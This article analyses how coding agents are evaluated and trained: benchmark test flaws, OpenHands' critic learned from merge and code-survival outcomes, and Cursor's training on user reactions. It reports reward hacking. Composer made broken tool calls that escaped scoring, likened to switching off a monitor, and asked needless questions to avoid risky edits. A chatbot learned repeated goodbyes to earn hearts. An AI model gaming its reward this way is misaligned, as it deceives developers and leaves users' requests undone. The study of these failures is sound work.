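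Overly strict tests can also reward an agent for having memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning suggests that it had learned the parameter from a later Django release. Because the projects' code is public, training data can include the fixes.

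OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken too. The best score on those tasks was 80.3%, so at least ten points of it must come from tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete patch passes.

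### Stricter standards for newer models

Studies of newer models have used other stand-ins for the maintainers. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write further tests for each Claude Opus 4.8 patch that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. A patch failed this audit if it failed a new test that the original human fix passed. Senior SWE-Bench, a separate benchmark, adds a check of code quality by two language models. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports the benchmark's results for Claude Opus 5.

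| Study | Agent's model | Passes the tests | Meets the stricter standard | Passing patches lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, adjusted approval | Five models up to late 2025 | 57.6% | 33.4% | 42% |
| Ma and colleagues, extra tests | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 58.2% | 32% |
| Ehrenberg, code quality | Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 44% |

The losses are similar in size, but they measure different things. Ma and colleagues' audit treats the original fix as the standard, so it may reject a valid patch that behaves differently. An earlier study, PatchDiff, suggests that it is often unclear whether such a patch is valid. According to Wu and colleagues, PatchDiff examined 77 patches whose behaviour differed suspiciously from the original fix, and classed 22 as wrong, 4 as correct and 51 as undecided. Ehrenberg's figures depend on language models' judgements of code quality, which may differ from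 maintainers' judgements.

Some newer models compare well with people at avoiding excess edits, which is one aspect of quality. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) measured the share of code edits in successful patches that was needed to pass the tests. The share was 90% for Claude Opus 5.5, about 4 percentage points higher than for the developers' own patches on the same tasks. It was only 77% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost 10 points below the developers. But an edit that isn't needed to pass the tests can still be useful, for instance if it handles a case they don't cover.

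### What a test can observe

A test checks how the code behaves on inputs chosen by the test's author. According to *SWE-ABS* (2026), tests can fall short by never running part of the changed code, or by running it and accepting the wrong behaviour. The paper's additional tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. However, adding tests to reduce false passes can easily create false fails. Wu and colleagues note that in the first version, 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the original fix, and the researchers had to revise or remove those tests.

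Some faults do not affect the code's current behaviour. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presents a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers wrote the benchmark's conditions for merging a patch into their own projects. One task asks the agent to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output.

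Both versions show the user the same text, so a test of the output cannot distinguish them. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer therefore required correct use of the function before merging. This was arguably also part of following instructions, since the task said to use the function for every warning.

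In this case, an expert foresaw the problem and wrote a criterion for it. In ordinary work, such a fault may go unnoticed until somebody has to change the code. Whether a project merges a patch and keeps it can therefore provide evidence that no test provides when the agent finishes.

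## Learning a critic from the few coding sessions with known outcomes

Most of the work that coding agents do lacks even a merge decision. OpenHands, which develops an open-source coding agent, collected 38,241 conversations between the agent and its users, but could link only about one in sixteen of the agent's pieces of work to a decision to merge or reject the code. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to train a critic from these few known outcomes, with help from the many conversations that had none.

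They first cut each conversation into segments. A segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent reports that it has finished. If a developer asks for a password-reset page, looks at the result and then asks for the reset link to expire sooner, the conversation has two segments. The whole collection has 151,837 segments.

### Merges and surviving code

Developers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a project. The first outcome signal is whether it was merged. All segments that contributed to the same pull request get the same label, 1 if it was merged and 0 if it was not. About 6% of the segments (9,750) have this label.

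The second signal, code survival, is the share of a segment's code that remains in the final merged version. An agent saves its changes in commits. If $C_s$ is the set of commits from segment $s$, then

$$\text{survival}(s) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the final version}}{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines added or modified in } c}.$$

Suppose the agent made two commits for the reset page, one of 50 lines and one of 30, and the merged version keeps 40 lines from the first and 20 from the second. Survival is then 60/80, or 0.75. The researchers labelled a segment only if the record clearly showed that the agent had made the commit, so just 4% of the segments (5,349) have a survival label.

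A merged pull request can include work from several conversations, so the merge doesn't show that each one went well. If the agent's reset page was unusable and the developer replaced it with her own, the project may still merge the pull request, and the segment that produced the unusable page gets a 1. A maintainer may also reject sound work, as METR's reviewers did with almost a third of the human patches.

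Code survival correctly gives the discarded page a 0, but it can also score working code too low. It matches lines by their file and text, so correct code counts as lost if the developer moves it to another file. Rewriting working code in the project's usual style also lowers the score.

Wrong code can survive too, if nobody looks at it closely. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar quantity in almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had agreed to log. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code when it wrote practically all of the committed code, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of it themselves. But a security scanner flagged about three times as many new weaknesses per line in the first group, so the higher survival may partly reflect less scrutiny.

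Tracking an agent's code after the merge would not show conclusively how good it was. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), a file's size and recent changes were better predictors of whether somebody would modify an agent's code than the code itself was. The results can also depend on the statistical method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compared code by the agent Devin with human code across projects. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people modified Devin's code sooner, but only 3 did after allowing for lines in the same project changing together.

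Neither signal covers work that produces no code, such as explaining existing code to the user. This was the most common specific request in the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied.

### Twenty-four features for every segment

To learn from the other segments, Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as a judge to mark each one on a rubric of 24 features. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests, repeating a failed action at least three times or adding things that nobody asked for. Nine describe the user's next message, including its overall sentiment and whether the user corrects the agent or asks it to undo something. The remaining two record technical failures, one for failures the agent caused and one for failures outside its control.

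The judge reads the segment and the user's next message, if she sent one, but not the outcome. If she replies "I said one hour, not one day", the judge might record that the user corrected the agent and that the agent ignored an instruction. Developers can also train an agent directly on such reactions, as the Qwen Team (2026) did in *The Verification Horizon*.

If the features described real faults, segments with a feature should succeed less often than segments without it. On SWE-bench they usually did, but in real sessions the pattern nearly disappeared. The table gives the difference in success rate between the two groups, in percentage points, for each feature.

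| Feature | SWE-bench | Real sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −5 |
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −1 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 | +6 |
| Unrequested additions | −2 | +4 |
| User asked to undo work | – | −13 |

In Wang and colleagues' detailed results for real sessions, eight of the thirteen agent faults were associated with slightly higher success, and four of those differences were statistically significant. Only two faults were significantly associated with failure. These results don't support the paper's statement that the faults generally remained associated with failure.

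The faults didn't necessarily help. An agent may repeat failed actions more often in long sessions, where a committed user keeps working until the code is good enough to merge. An unrequested addition may survive because nobody bothers to remove it. Still, simply counting these faults would give a developer a poor estimate of whether real users kept the work.

### Training on features and outcomes together

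The critic starts from Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters. It reads a segment and produces a probability for each feature and one for success. In simplified form, training minimizes

$$L = \sum_{s} L_{\text{features}}(s) + \sum_{s \in K} L_{\text{outcome}}(s),$$

where the first sum covers all the training segments and the second covers only the set $K$ with known outcomes. Each term is large when the critic's prediction is far from the label.

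The features make the unlabelled work useful for training. A typical segment is about 38,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and the training data contain only 4,266 survival labels. A model trained on those labels alone has to learn which details of a long record matter, and it can easily learn coincidences instead. Training on the features teaches the critic, from about 150,000 segments, to detect such details, for example that the agent ignored an error message. The outcome labels then only have to teach it how those details relate to success.

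The features are o3's judgments, so its errors pass into the critic. Wang and colleagues checked how well the critic reproduces o3's marks, but that check doesn't establish whether the marks are right.

The survival label also needs a definition of success. The researchers tried three versions, which can be compared on the reset page, where survival was 0.75. The first counts a segment as successful only if all its code survives, so the page counts as a failure. The second requires at least half the code to survive, so the page counts as a success. The third trains the critic to predict the surviving fraction itself.

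### Predicting real outcomes

The main measure of the critic's accuracy is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) gives a simple definition. If $p^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen success and $p^-$ that of a randomly chosen failure, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr[p^+ > p^-] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[p^+ = p^-].$$

If a critic scores two successful sessions 0.9 and 0.6, and two failed sessions 0.7 and 0.2, it ranks the success higher in three of the four success-failure pairs, so its AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering gives 1.

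Wang and colleagues tested the critics on 1,547 real segments with merge labels, of which 1,083 also had survival labels. The last column of the table covers a separate test on SWE-bench, in which each critic had to choose the best of eight attempts.

| Critic's training | AUC on real outcomes | Success when choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | 0.48 (merge), 0.45 (survival) | 45.6% |
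| Merge labels only | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merge labels and features | 0.58 | 72.1% |
| Survival labels only | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Features, all code must survive | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Features, at least half must survive | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Features, exact fraction | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The critic trained only on benchmark data predicted real outcomes no better than chance. It was trained on 4,238 attempts at SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks similar to SWE-bench, with test results as labels. The critic trained only on survival labels had a similar number of real outcomes and reached 0.65, so the kind of data mattered.

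Still, the benchmark-trained critic in the OpenHands study was weak even on the kind of task it had trained for. It did worse than random at choosing among attempts on SWE-bench. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found that critics with fewer than 5,000 training examples can choose worse as the number of attempts grows, while those with more than 20,000 generally improve. Its own benchmark-trained critic reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 on SWE-bench, compared with 0.59 for the OpenHands critic. The OpenHands study therefore leaves open whether a good benchmark critic would also fail on real outcomes.

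The best survival critic reached an AUC of 0.69, so it ranks a random success above a random failure about seven times in ten. That is useful, but not accurate enough to rely on its score for a single piece of work. The AUC also depended on how success was defined, and fell close to chance when half-surviving code counted as a success or when the critic predicted the exact fraction that survived.

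That sensitivity weakens one of the paper's arguments for using survival. Wang and colleagues prefer survival to merging partly because a fraction can record partial success. But their best critic does not account for partial success, and the one trained to predict the fraction was barely better than guessing.

OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), a blog post about the study, presents the AUCs of 0.58 for merging and 0.69 for survival as evidence that survival is the better signal. However, each critic predicted its own kind of label, so the difference may only mean that survival is easier to predict. The comparison also leaves out the merge critic without features, which reached 0.64, almost level with the survival critic without features.

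### When a high F1 score means little

The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. On merge outcomes, every critic scored 0.85 or 0.86, about what a critic that accepted everything would score. Projects merged about 75% of these segments, so accepting everything would give a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, and thus an F1 of 0.86. Even the benchmark-only critic, with its AUC of 0.48, scored 0.85.

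The best critic scored an F1 of 0.71 on survival, while accepting everything would score 0.70. Its precision of 0.60 and recall of 0.87 imply a false-pass rate of about two thirds. Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and the outcomes would be about 0.2. A stricter cut-off would catch more failures but also reject more good work.

The same problem appears in newer work. Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier, described in *SWE-Critix*, to judge coding attempts and explain its verdicts. Before training, the model had an F1 of 0.75 for recognizing successes but caught only 51 of 14,704 failures. After training, it caught 64% of failures, and its accuracy rose from 57% to 78%, compared with 66% for accepting every attempt. The labels came from unit tests, so the result is only weak evidence about whether such a critic could predict what real users keep.

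### Choosing among eight attempts

Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic could improve an agent's results on SWE-bench Verified. For each of the 500 tasks they had eight attempts, four by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by one running on Claude Opus 4.5. They focused on the 148 tasks where some attempts passed the tests and others failed, because on the other tasks it makes no difference which attempt is chosen.

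On those tasks, the best critic chose a passing attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Over all 500 tasks, the gain falls from 15.9 points to about 4.7. In a separate evaluation, *SWE-World* (2026) found a similar gain for an earlier and much larger critic from OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (2025). That critic raised another agent's success rate from 55.0% with one attempt to 59.6% with eight, while a verifier that predicts a full test report reached 68.2%.

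Adding the features helped much more here than on real outcomes. The survival critic's success rate at choosing rose from 63.6% to 73.8%, and the merge critic's rose from 57.1% to 72.1%, even though the merge critic became worse at predicting merges. This fits the earlier comparison, in which the same faults predicted failure on SWE-bench but not in real sessions.

AUC is a poor guide to how well a critic chooses between attempts at the same task. On SWE-bench, three of the survival critics had the same AUC of 0.62, but they chose successful attempts 73.8%, 63.6% and 45.6% of the time. AUC also compares attempts at different tasks, so a critic can score well by recognizing easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same one. Shum and colleagues give another reason AUC can mislead, which is that a single bad attempt with a very high score is enough to spoil the choice.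 Part of the 0.69 on real outcomes could likewise come from recognizing simple requests or users who keep whatever the agent writes.

### Transfer between models

A critic is more useful if it also works for agents it wasn't trained on. The next table shows the gain over a random choice, in percentage points, when the critic chose among four attempts by one model or among all eight attempts.

| Critic's training | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Both |
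|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark data only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival labels only | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Features, all code must survive | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Features, at least half must survive | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Features, exact fraction | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that features make the critic reliable across models, because the version without them helped with Sonnet but hurt with Opus. The features seem to prevent the large loss on Opus, but the gains are small, and one of the three versions with features still did slightly worse than random on Opus. A gain of 2.6 points on at most 148 tasks amounts to fewer than four tasks. The test also covers only two models from the same company, running in the same agent software.

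The best critic gained far more when choosing among both models' attempts than among either model's alone. Having eight attempts instead of four probably isn't the main reason, because the critic already gained 8.9 points when choosing between just two attempts from the combined set. More likely, it often favours the model that does better on a given task, or the better model overall. This can help a developer who runs several models, but one who runs a single model should expect a gain closer to 3 or 4 points on the tasks where attempts differ. Comparing the critic with a rule that always picks the stronger model would help separate these explanations.

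### Stopping at the first good attempt

The critic can also reduce the number of attempts if the agent makes them one at a time and stops when one scores above 0.5. With this rule, the best critic gained 17.7 points over a random choice and needed 1.35 attempts on average. The paper reports this as an 83% saving compared with making all eight attempts, but a random choice needs only one, so the critic requires 35% more attempts than that baseline.

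It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the critic's judgment. The benchmark-only critic chose worse than random among eight attempts, yet it gained 12.9 points under the stopping rule, so much of the improvement may come from the procedure or the way the baseline was calculated. The 4.8-point difference between the two critics is safer evidence that the better one contributed something. The better critic also needed far fewer attempts, 1.35 instead of 5.12.

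### Selecting examples for training

In a final test, Wang and colleagues used the critic to choose examples for training another agent. They trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on three sets of 3,673 real segments and measured how many of SWE-bench's 500 tasks it solved.

| Training examples | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
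| Segments with the critic's highest scores | 239 | 47.8% |
| Segments whose code all survived | 252 | 50.4% |

The model trained on the critic's selection solved only six more tasks than the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. Selecting segments by their observed outcome worked better, even though that method could use only the few segments with a survival label, while the critic could choose from the whole collection. Developers who know the outcome therefore have little reason to use the critic's prediction instead. The critic might help with the 96% of the data that has no survival label, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that it finds good examples there.

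### Speed and use in the product

The critic's clearest advantage is speed. It takes about 1.1 seconds to mark all the features of a segment, while o3 takes 17 seconds. Wang and colleagues timed only ten segments, but a sixteenfold difference is too large for the small sample to matter much. A developer can score an agent's work while the user waits, or compare many attempts quickly.

The saving comes only after o3 has marked the whole collection. At 17 seconds per segment, that takes about 700 hours of processing, although many segments can run at once. The comparison also covers only the marking of features. Wang and colleagues report no AUC for a judge that predicts merging or survival directly, so a slower judge might be more accurate than the critic.

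OpenHands has built the critic into its product as an early filter. Wang and Smith (2026), in *The Verification Stack*, describe it as the first of two verification layers. It scores the agent's work before the agent submits any code, and separate agents then review the changes and try out the software.

OpenHands' documentation, *Critic (Experimental)*, still calls the feature highly experimental. If the user turns on automatic refinement, the software sends the agent back to check its work when the critic's predicted chance of success is below 60% or its predicted probability of any single fault is above 75%. By default, it repeats this up to three times.

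Under the rule for single faults, the critic can send work back for insufficient testing, even though that fault made almost no difference to whether real users kept the code. More testing may still be worth the time if it finds bugs that users miss. The survival label does not measure that benefit, because users keep code with an unnoticed bug as readily as code without one.

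## Using user reactions as the reward: Cursor's coding models

OpenHands used developers' decisions to train a critic. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses its customers' reactions to train the coding models themselves. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. In March 2026 it described a similar method for Composer, the model behind its coding agent. (SpaceX bought the company in August and renamed the product Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

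### When a suggestion is worth showing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or reject it by continuing to type. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

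$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25, so a model that maximizes the reward shows a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The 25% is the developer's choice. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion*, worked out what the threshold should be if the aim is to save the programmer time:

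$$p^* = \frac{\text{time to check} + \text{time spent waiting}}{\text{time to write the code after rejecting} - \text{time to edit it after accepting}}.$$

Suppose she needs 3 seconds to check a suggestion and doesn't have to wait for it. Writing the code herself would take 20 seconds, and tidying up an accepted suggestion takes 8. Accepting therefore saves 12 seconds, and the threshold is 3/12, or 25%. It would be lower for a long function that is quick to check. But these times are hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time.

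Tab's training method makes high-reward suggestions more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The calculation for each update is valid only for suggestions by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release one update to users before it can compute the next. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected, which is what the reward was designed to encourage.

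Acceptance alone would be a poor measure of usefulness, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to choose how much of a correct solution to show for 164 programming problems. When the first lines were already written, the model selected a suggestion at most a fifth as long as the full solution on more than 60 problems. On at least 40, it selected a single token. This may be why Cursor's full reward includes size. GitHub's *The road to better completions* similarly reports a 20% increase in the characters that users accept and keep, alongside a 12% rise in the acceptance rate.

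Developers may also reject a suggestion for reasons that have little to do with the suggestion itself. In a study of 21 programmers, Mozannar and colleagues could predict acceptance with 62% accuracy from the editor's records, and with 84% accuracy when they also knew what the programmer had been doing, such as thinking or reading documentation. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers who had accepted more suggestions in the past tended to accept more of the new ones.

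### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer learns mostly in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they added a training loop that uses real sessions.

The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals and uses them to update the model's weights. It then runs the new version on several evaluation suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

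One of these suites is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task has a description of only 390 characters and requires changes to 181 lines. Testing on this suite can catch a model version that pleases users but writes worse code, if the tasks cover the kind of code that got worse.

Jackson and colleagues do not list the reactions that make up the reward. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures that Cursor uses in live experiments. One is the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed periods, much like the survival label in the OpenHands study. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message and judges whether she was satisfied. The agent probably did its job if she moves on to the next feature, but not if she pastes in the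 error report from a crash.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Edits persisted 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself and gave no baselines or margins of error. The first two figures also measure behaviour close to what the training rewards, so they are better evidence that the training worked than that the code improved.

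Persistence can rise even when no edit gets better. Suppose an agent makes 60 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 40 risky ones, of which they keep 50%, so they keep 74% overall. If the agent skips half of the risky edits, the figure rises to 80%, but users lose ten edits they would have kept.

### Two failures of the reward

Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point. It also learned to make broken tool calls. Jackson and colleagues disclosed both problems.

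Composer learned to make broken tool calls because Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, an ordinary attempt usually received a negative reward, but an attempt with a broken call received none. Training makes penalized actions less likely, which makes the remaining actions more likely because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. Broken calls could therefore become more common without ever receiving a positive reward. In a monitored decision process, this corresponds to learning an action that switches off the monitor.

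Cursor had not been scoring attempts with invalid calls. It now includes them as negative examples, though the post does not explain how the company noticed the problem. The penalty should apply only when the model is at fault, and Heule and Katz describe error records that already separate the model's mistakes from outages at outside services.

In the other failure, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell. Cursor was monitoring that share, so it noticed the decline and changed the reward function to stabilize the share.

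Composer's reward had no penalty for leaving clear requests undone. For Tab, a reward of 0 for doing nothing makes sense, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But Composer's user has asked for something, and a needless question delays it. With Tab's simplified values, an edit with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.05, so asking a question, which scores 0, is better. If a needless question scored −0.10, attempting the edit would be better.

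Penalizing every question equally would discourage useful ones, such as asking which accounts to delete when a user says only "the old accounts". Cursor has not published its new formula, but the technical report lists evaluations for both kinds of mistake. One tests how the model handles ambiguous requests, and another whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question.

### Are users harder to fool than benchmarks?

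Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more ways to exploit the reward, but argue that doing so is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and will object, so each attempted hack is in effect a bug report. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

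However, that condition did not hold in either of the disclosed cases. Users who received needless questions were presumably annoyed, but the reward still favoured those questions. Cursor found the problem in a chart of editing rates, and it could run the same kind of check in a simulation. When Composer 2.5 exploited the rewards on synthetic tasks, Cursor found out through automated monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

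The argument is more convincing for faults that users notice quickly. If the agent's code crashes, the user will probably complain within minutes. But if the agent builds a password-reset page whose links never expire, the user may test a link, see that it works, and move on to the next feature, which counts as a sign of satisfaction. If someone discovers the fault 30 days later, training will already have rewarded the agent for the page, and Cursor may have released as many as 144 newer versions.

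Slower measures could catch some of these faults. Cursor reports a study in which the share of pull requests that developers later reverted did not change significantly, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. These results are mildly reassuring about Cursor's agents in general, but they don't isolate the effect of training on user reactions.

Users may also reward a hack. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly with a model that predicted whether a user would react to a message with a heart. They tested three versions, each on at least a million live prompts.

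| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, because it came from a separate model trained on annotators' preferences. Still, the version with the most obvious hack received the most hearts. Cursor's signals include dissatisfaction, which hearts do not record, so Cursor might have noticed the problem sooner.

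### Noise and bias in user reactions

Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Most users who liked an answer did nothing, so a missing heart says little about its quality. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the problem formally by separating a user's hidden preference from whether she reacts at all. If only pleased users send hearts, then

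$$\Pr(\text{heart}) = \Pr(\text{pleased}) \times \Pr(\text{sends a heart} \mid \text{pleased}).$$

Suppose 90% of readers like an explanation of a tax rule, and one in 1,000 of them sends a heart. Only 50% like a warm goodbye, but one in 100 of them sends a heart. The goodbye gets more than five times as many hearts per message, so training a model on hearts will favor the goodbye.

Jackson and colleagues say that their reward is noisy and needs large batches of data. Large batches average out random noise, such as a distracted user rejecting good code, but they don't remove a bias that affects many users in the same way, as the goodbyes did in a test with millions of prompts.

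Written replies carry more information than a heart, but they are also hard to use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two large collections of chatbot conversations. Later in a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and little of it was positive. Some users praised the chatbot for answering harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better. Using the content of users' complaints to produce better training examples improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

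*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that such studies underestimate the value of feedback because they rely on language-model judges. In the paper, two models revised answers that real users had criticized. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the criticism and 70% when it did not, compared with 53% and 26% for the smaller model. But when only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

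It is uncertain whether the revisions worked, because another judge decided whether each one had addressed the criticism. On the real conversations, that judge agreed only weakly with human annotation (kappa 0.24). The evidence is stronger for answers into which the researchers had inserted known errors, where kappa was 0.81. On those answers, feedback raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller.

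Feedback that helps a model answer one user may not improve its answers to others. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not necessarily bad. A model classified only 47.9% of the real feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. In coding, too, a follow-up that sounds dissatisfied may only add a requirement the user had not mentioned.

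Other developers also face these problems. Meta trained models to predict several user signals for the chatbots described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), but according to the paper, how to use these signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open research question.

### Longer tasks and fewer reactions

In March, Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback will then be less frequent but "crisper", because the user judges a complete result instead of a single edit.

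A complete result is closer to what the user wanted, and an agent can't make it look finished by postponing the difficult part. But with fewer reactions to learn from, each one has to be much more reliable. With a tenth as many, the random noise in each would have to be about a third as large for the average to be equally precise. Users who return to hundreds of changed lines may not judge them that carefully, given the signs of light scrutiny in the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied.

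Long tasks also don't fit a five-hour cycle. By the time a user sees the result of an eight-hour task, Cursor may have replaced the version that started it. The company can release new versions less often or train on data from older ones. Jackson and colleagues say that using older data makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

A single reaction to a day's work also reveals little about which step went wrong. For Composer 2.5, released in May, Cursor added written feedback at the faulty step during training. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training software inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point and trains the model towards the response it gives with the reminder. This works for mistakes that software can recognize without the user, but a misunderstanding of what she wanted may become apparent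 only when she returns.

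## Estimating progress before a task is finished

If nobody sees an agent's work until the end of the day, a developer may want to score it while the agent is still working. The developer could use the score to help the agent choose its next action, or to reward individual steps in training.

### Why steps are harder to score than results

The web agent in the earlier example has to offer $5,000 for the cheapest red Toyota on a classifieds site. It opens the wrong car's page, presses the back button and opens the right one. The first click was a mistake, but it added only two actions. The agent then leaves the right page to log in, which looks like a detour, but it can't comment without an account. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses similar cases to argue that "correct" and "incorrect" are poor labels for an agent's steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026)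 adds that long tasks have many valid routes, so several different actions may be right at the same point.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether apparent mistakes lower an agent's chance of success. They restarted coding agents from intermediate points of failed attempts and measured how often the agents then succeeded. At 66% of the steps that language-model judges had labelled as the mistake, the chance of success did not drop. The newest judges also found mistakes in at least 8 of 10 successful attempts.

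Estimating progress remains difficult even with human labels. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a benchmark in which people marked only about 500 of roughly 5,000 steps as errors, so a judge that approved every step would be right about 90% of the time. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested 20 models on human-labelled steps and found that they can lean towards positive labels and struggle to recognize steps that neither help nor harm.

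### Progress as a change in the chance of success

A more useful definition starts from the chance that the attempt will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. A step's progress is the change in that chance. If $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, then

$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t), \qquad \text{progress}_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

With invented numbers, the Toyota task might go as follows.

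| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the wrong car's page | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Goes back and opens the right page | 0.48 | 0.60 | +0.12 |
| Leaves the page to log in | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| Posts the offer | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 |

The four scores add up to 0.50, the final result minus the chance of success at the start. If the agent had irreversibly posted the offer under the wrong car, the last step would have scored −0.90, and the earlier scores would be unchanged. These step scores differ from the Universal Verifier's process score, which gives full marks for a reasonable step even when it achieves nothing.

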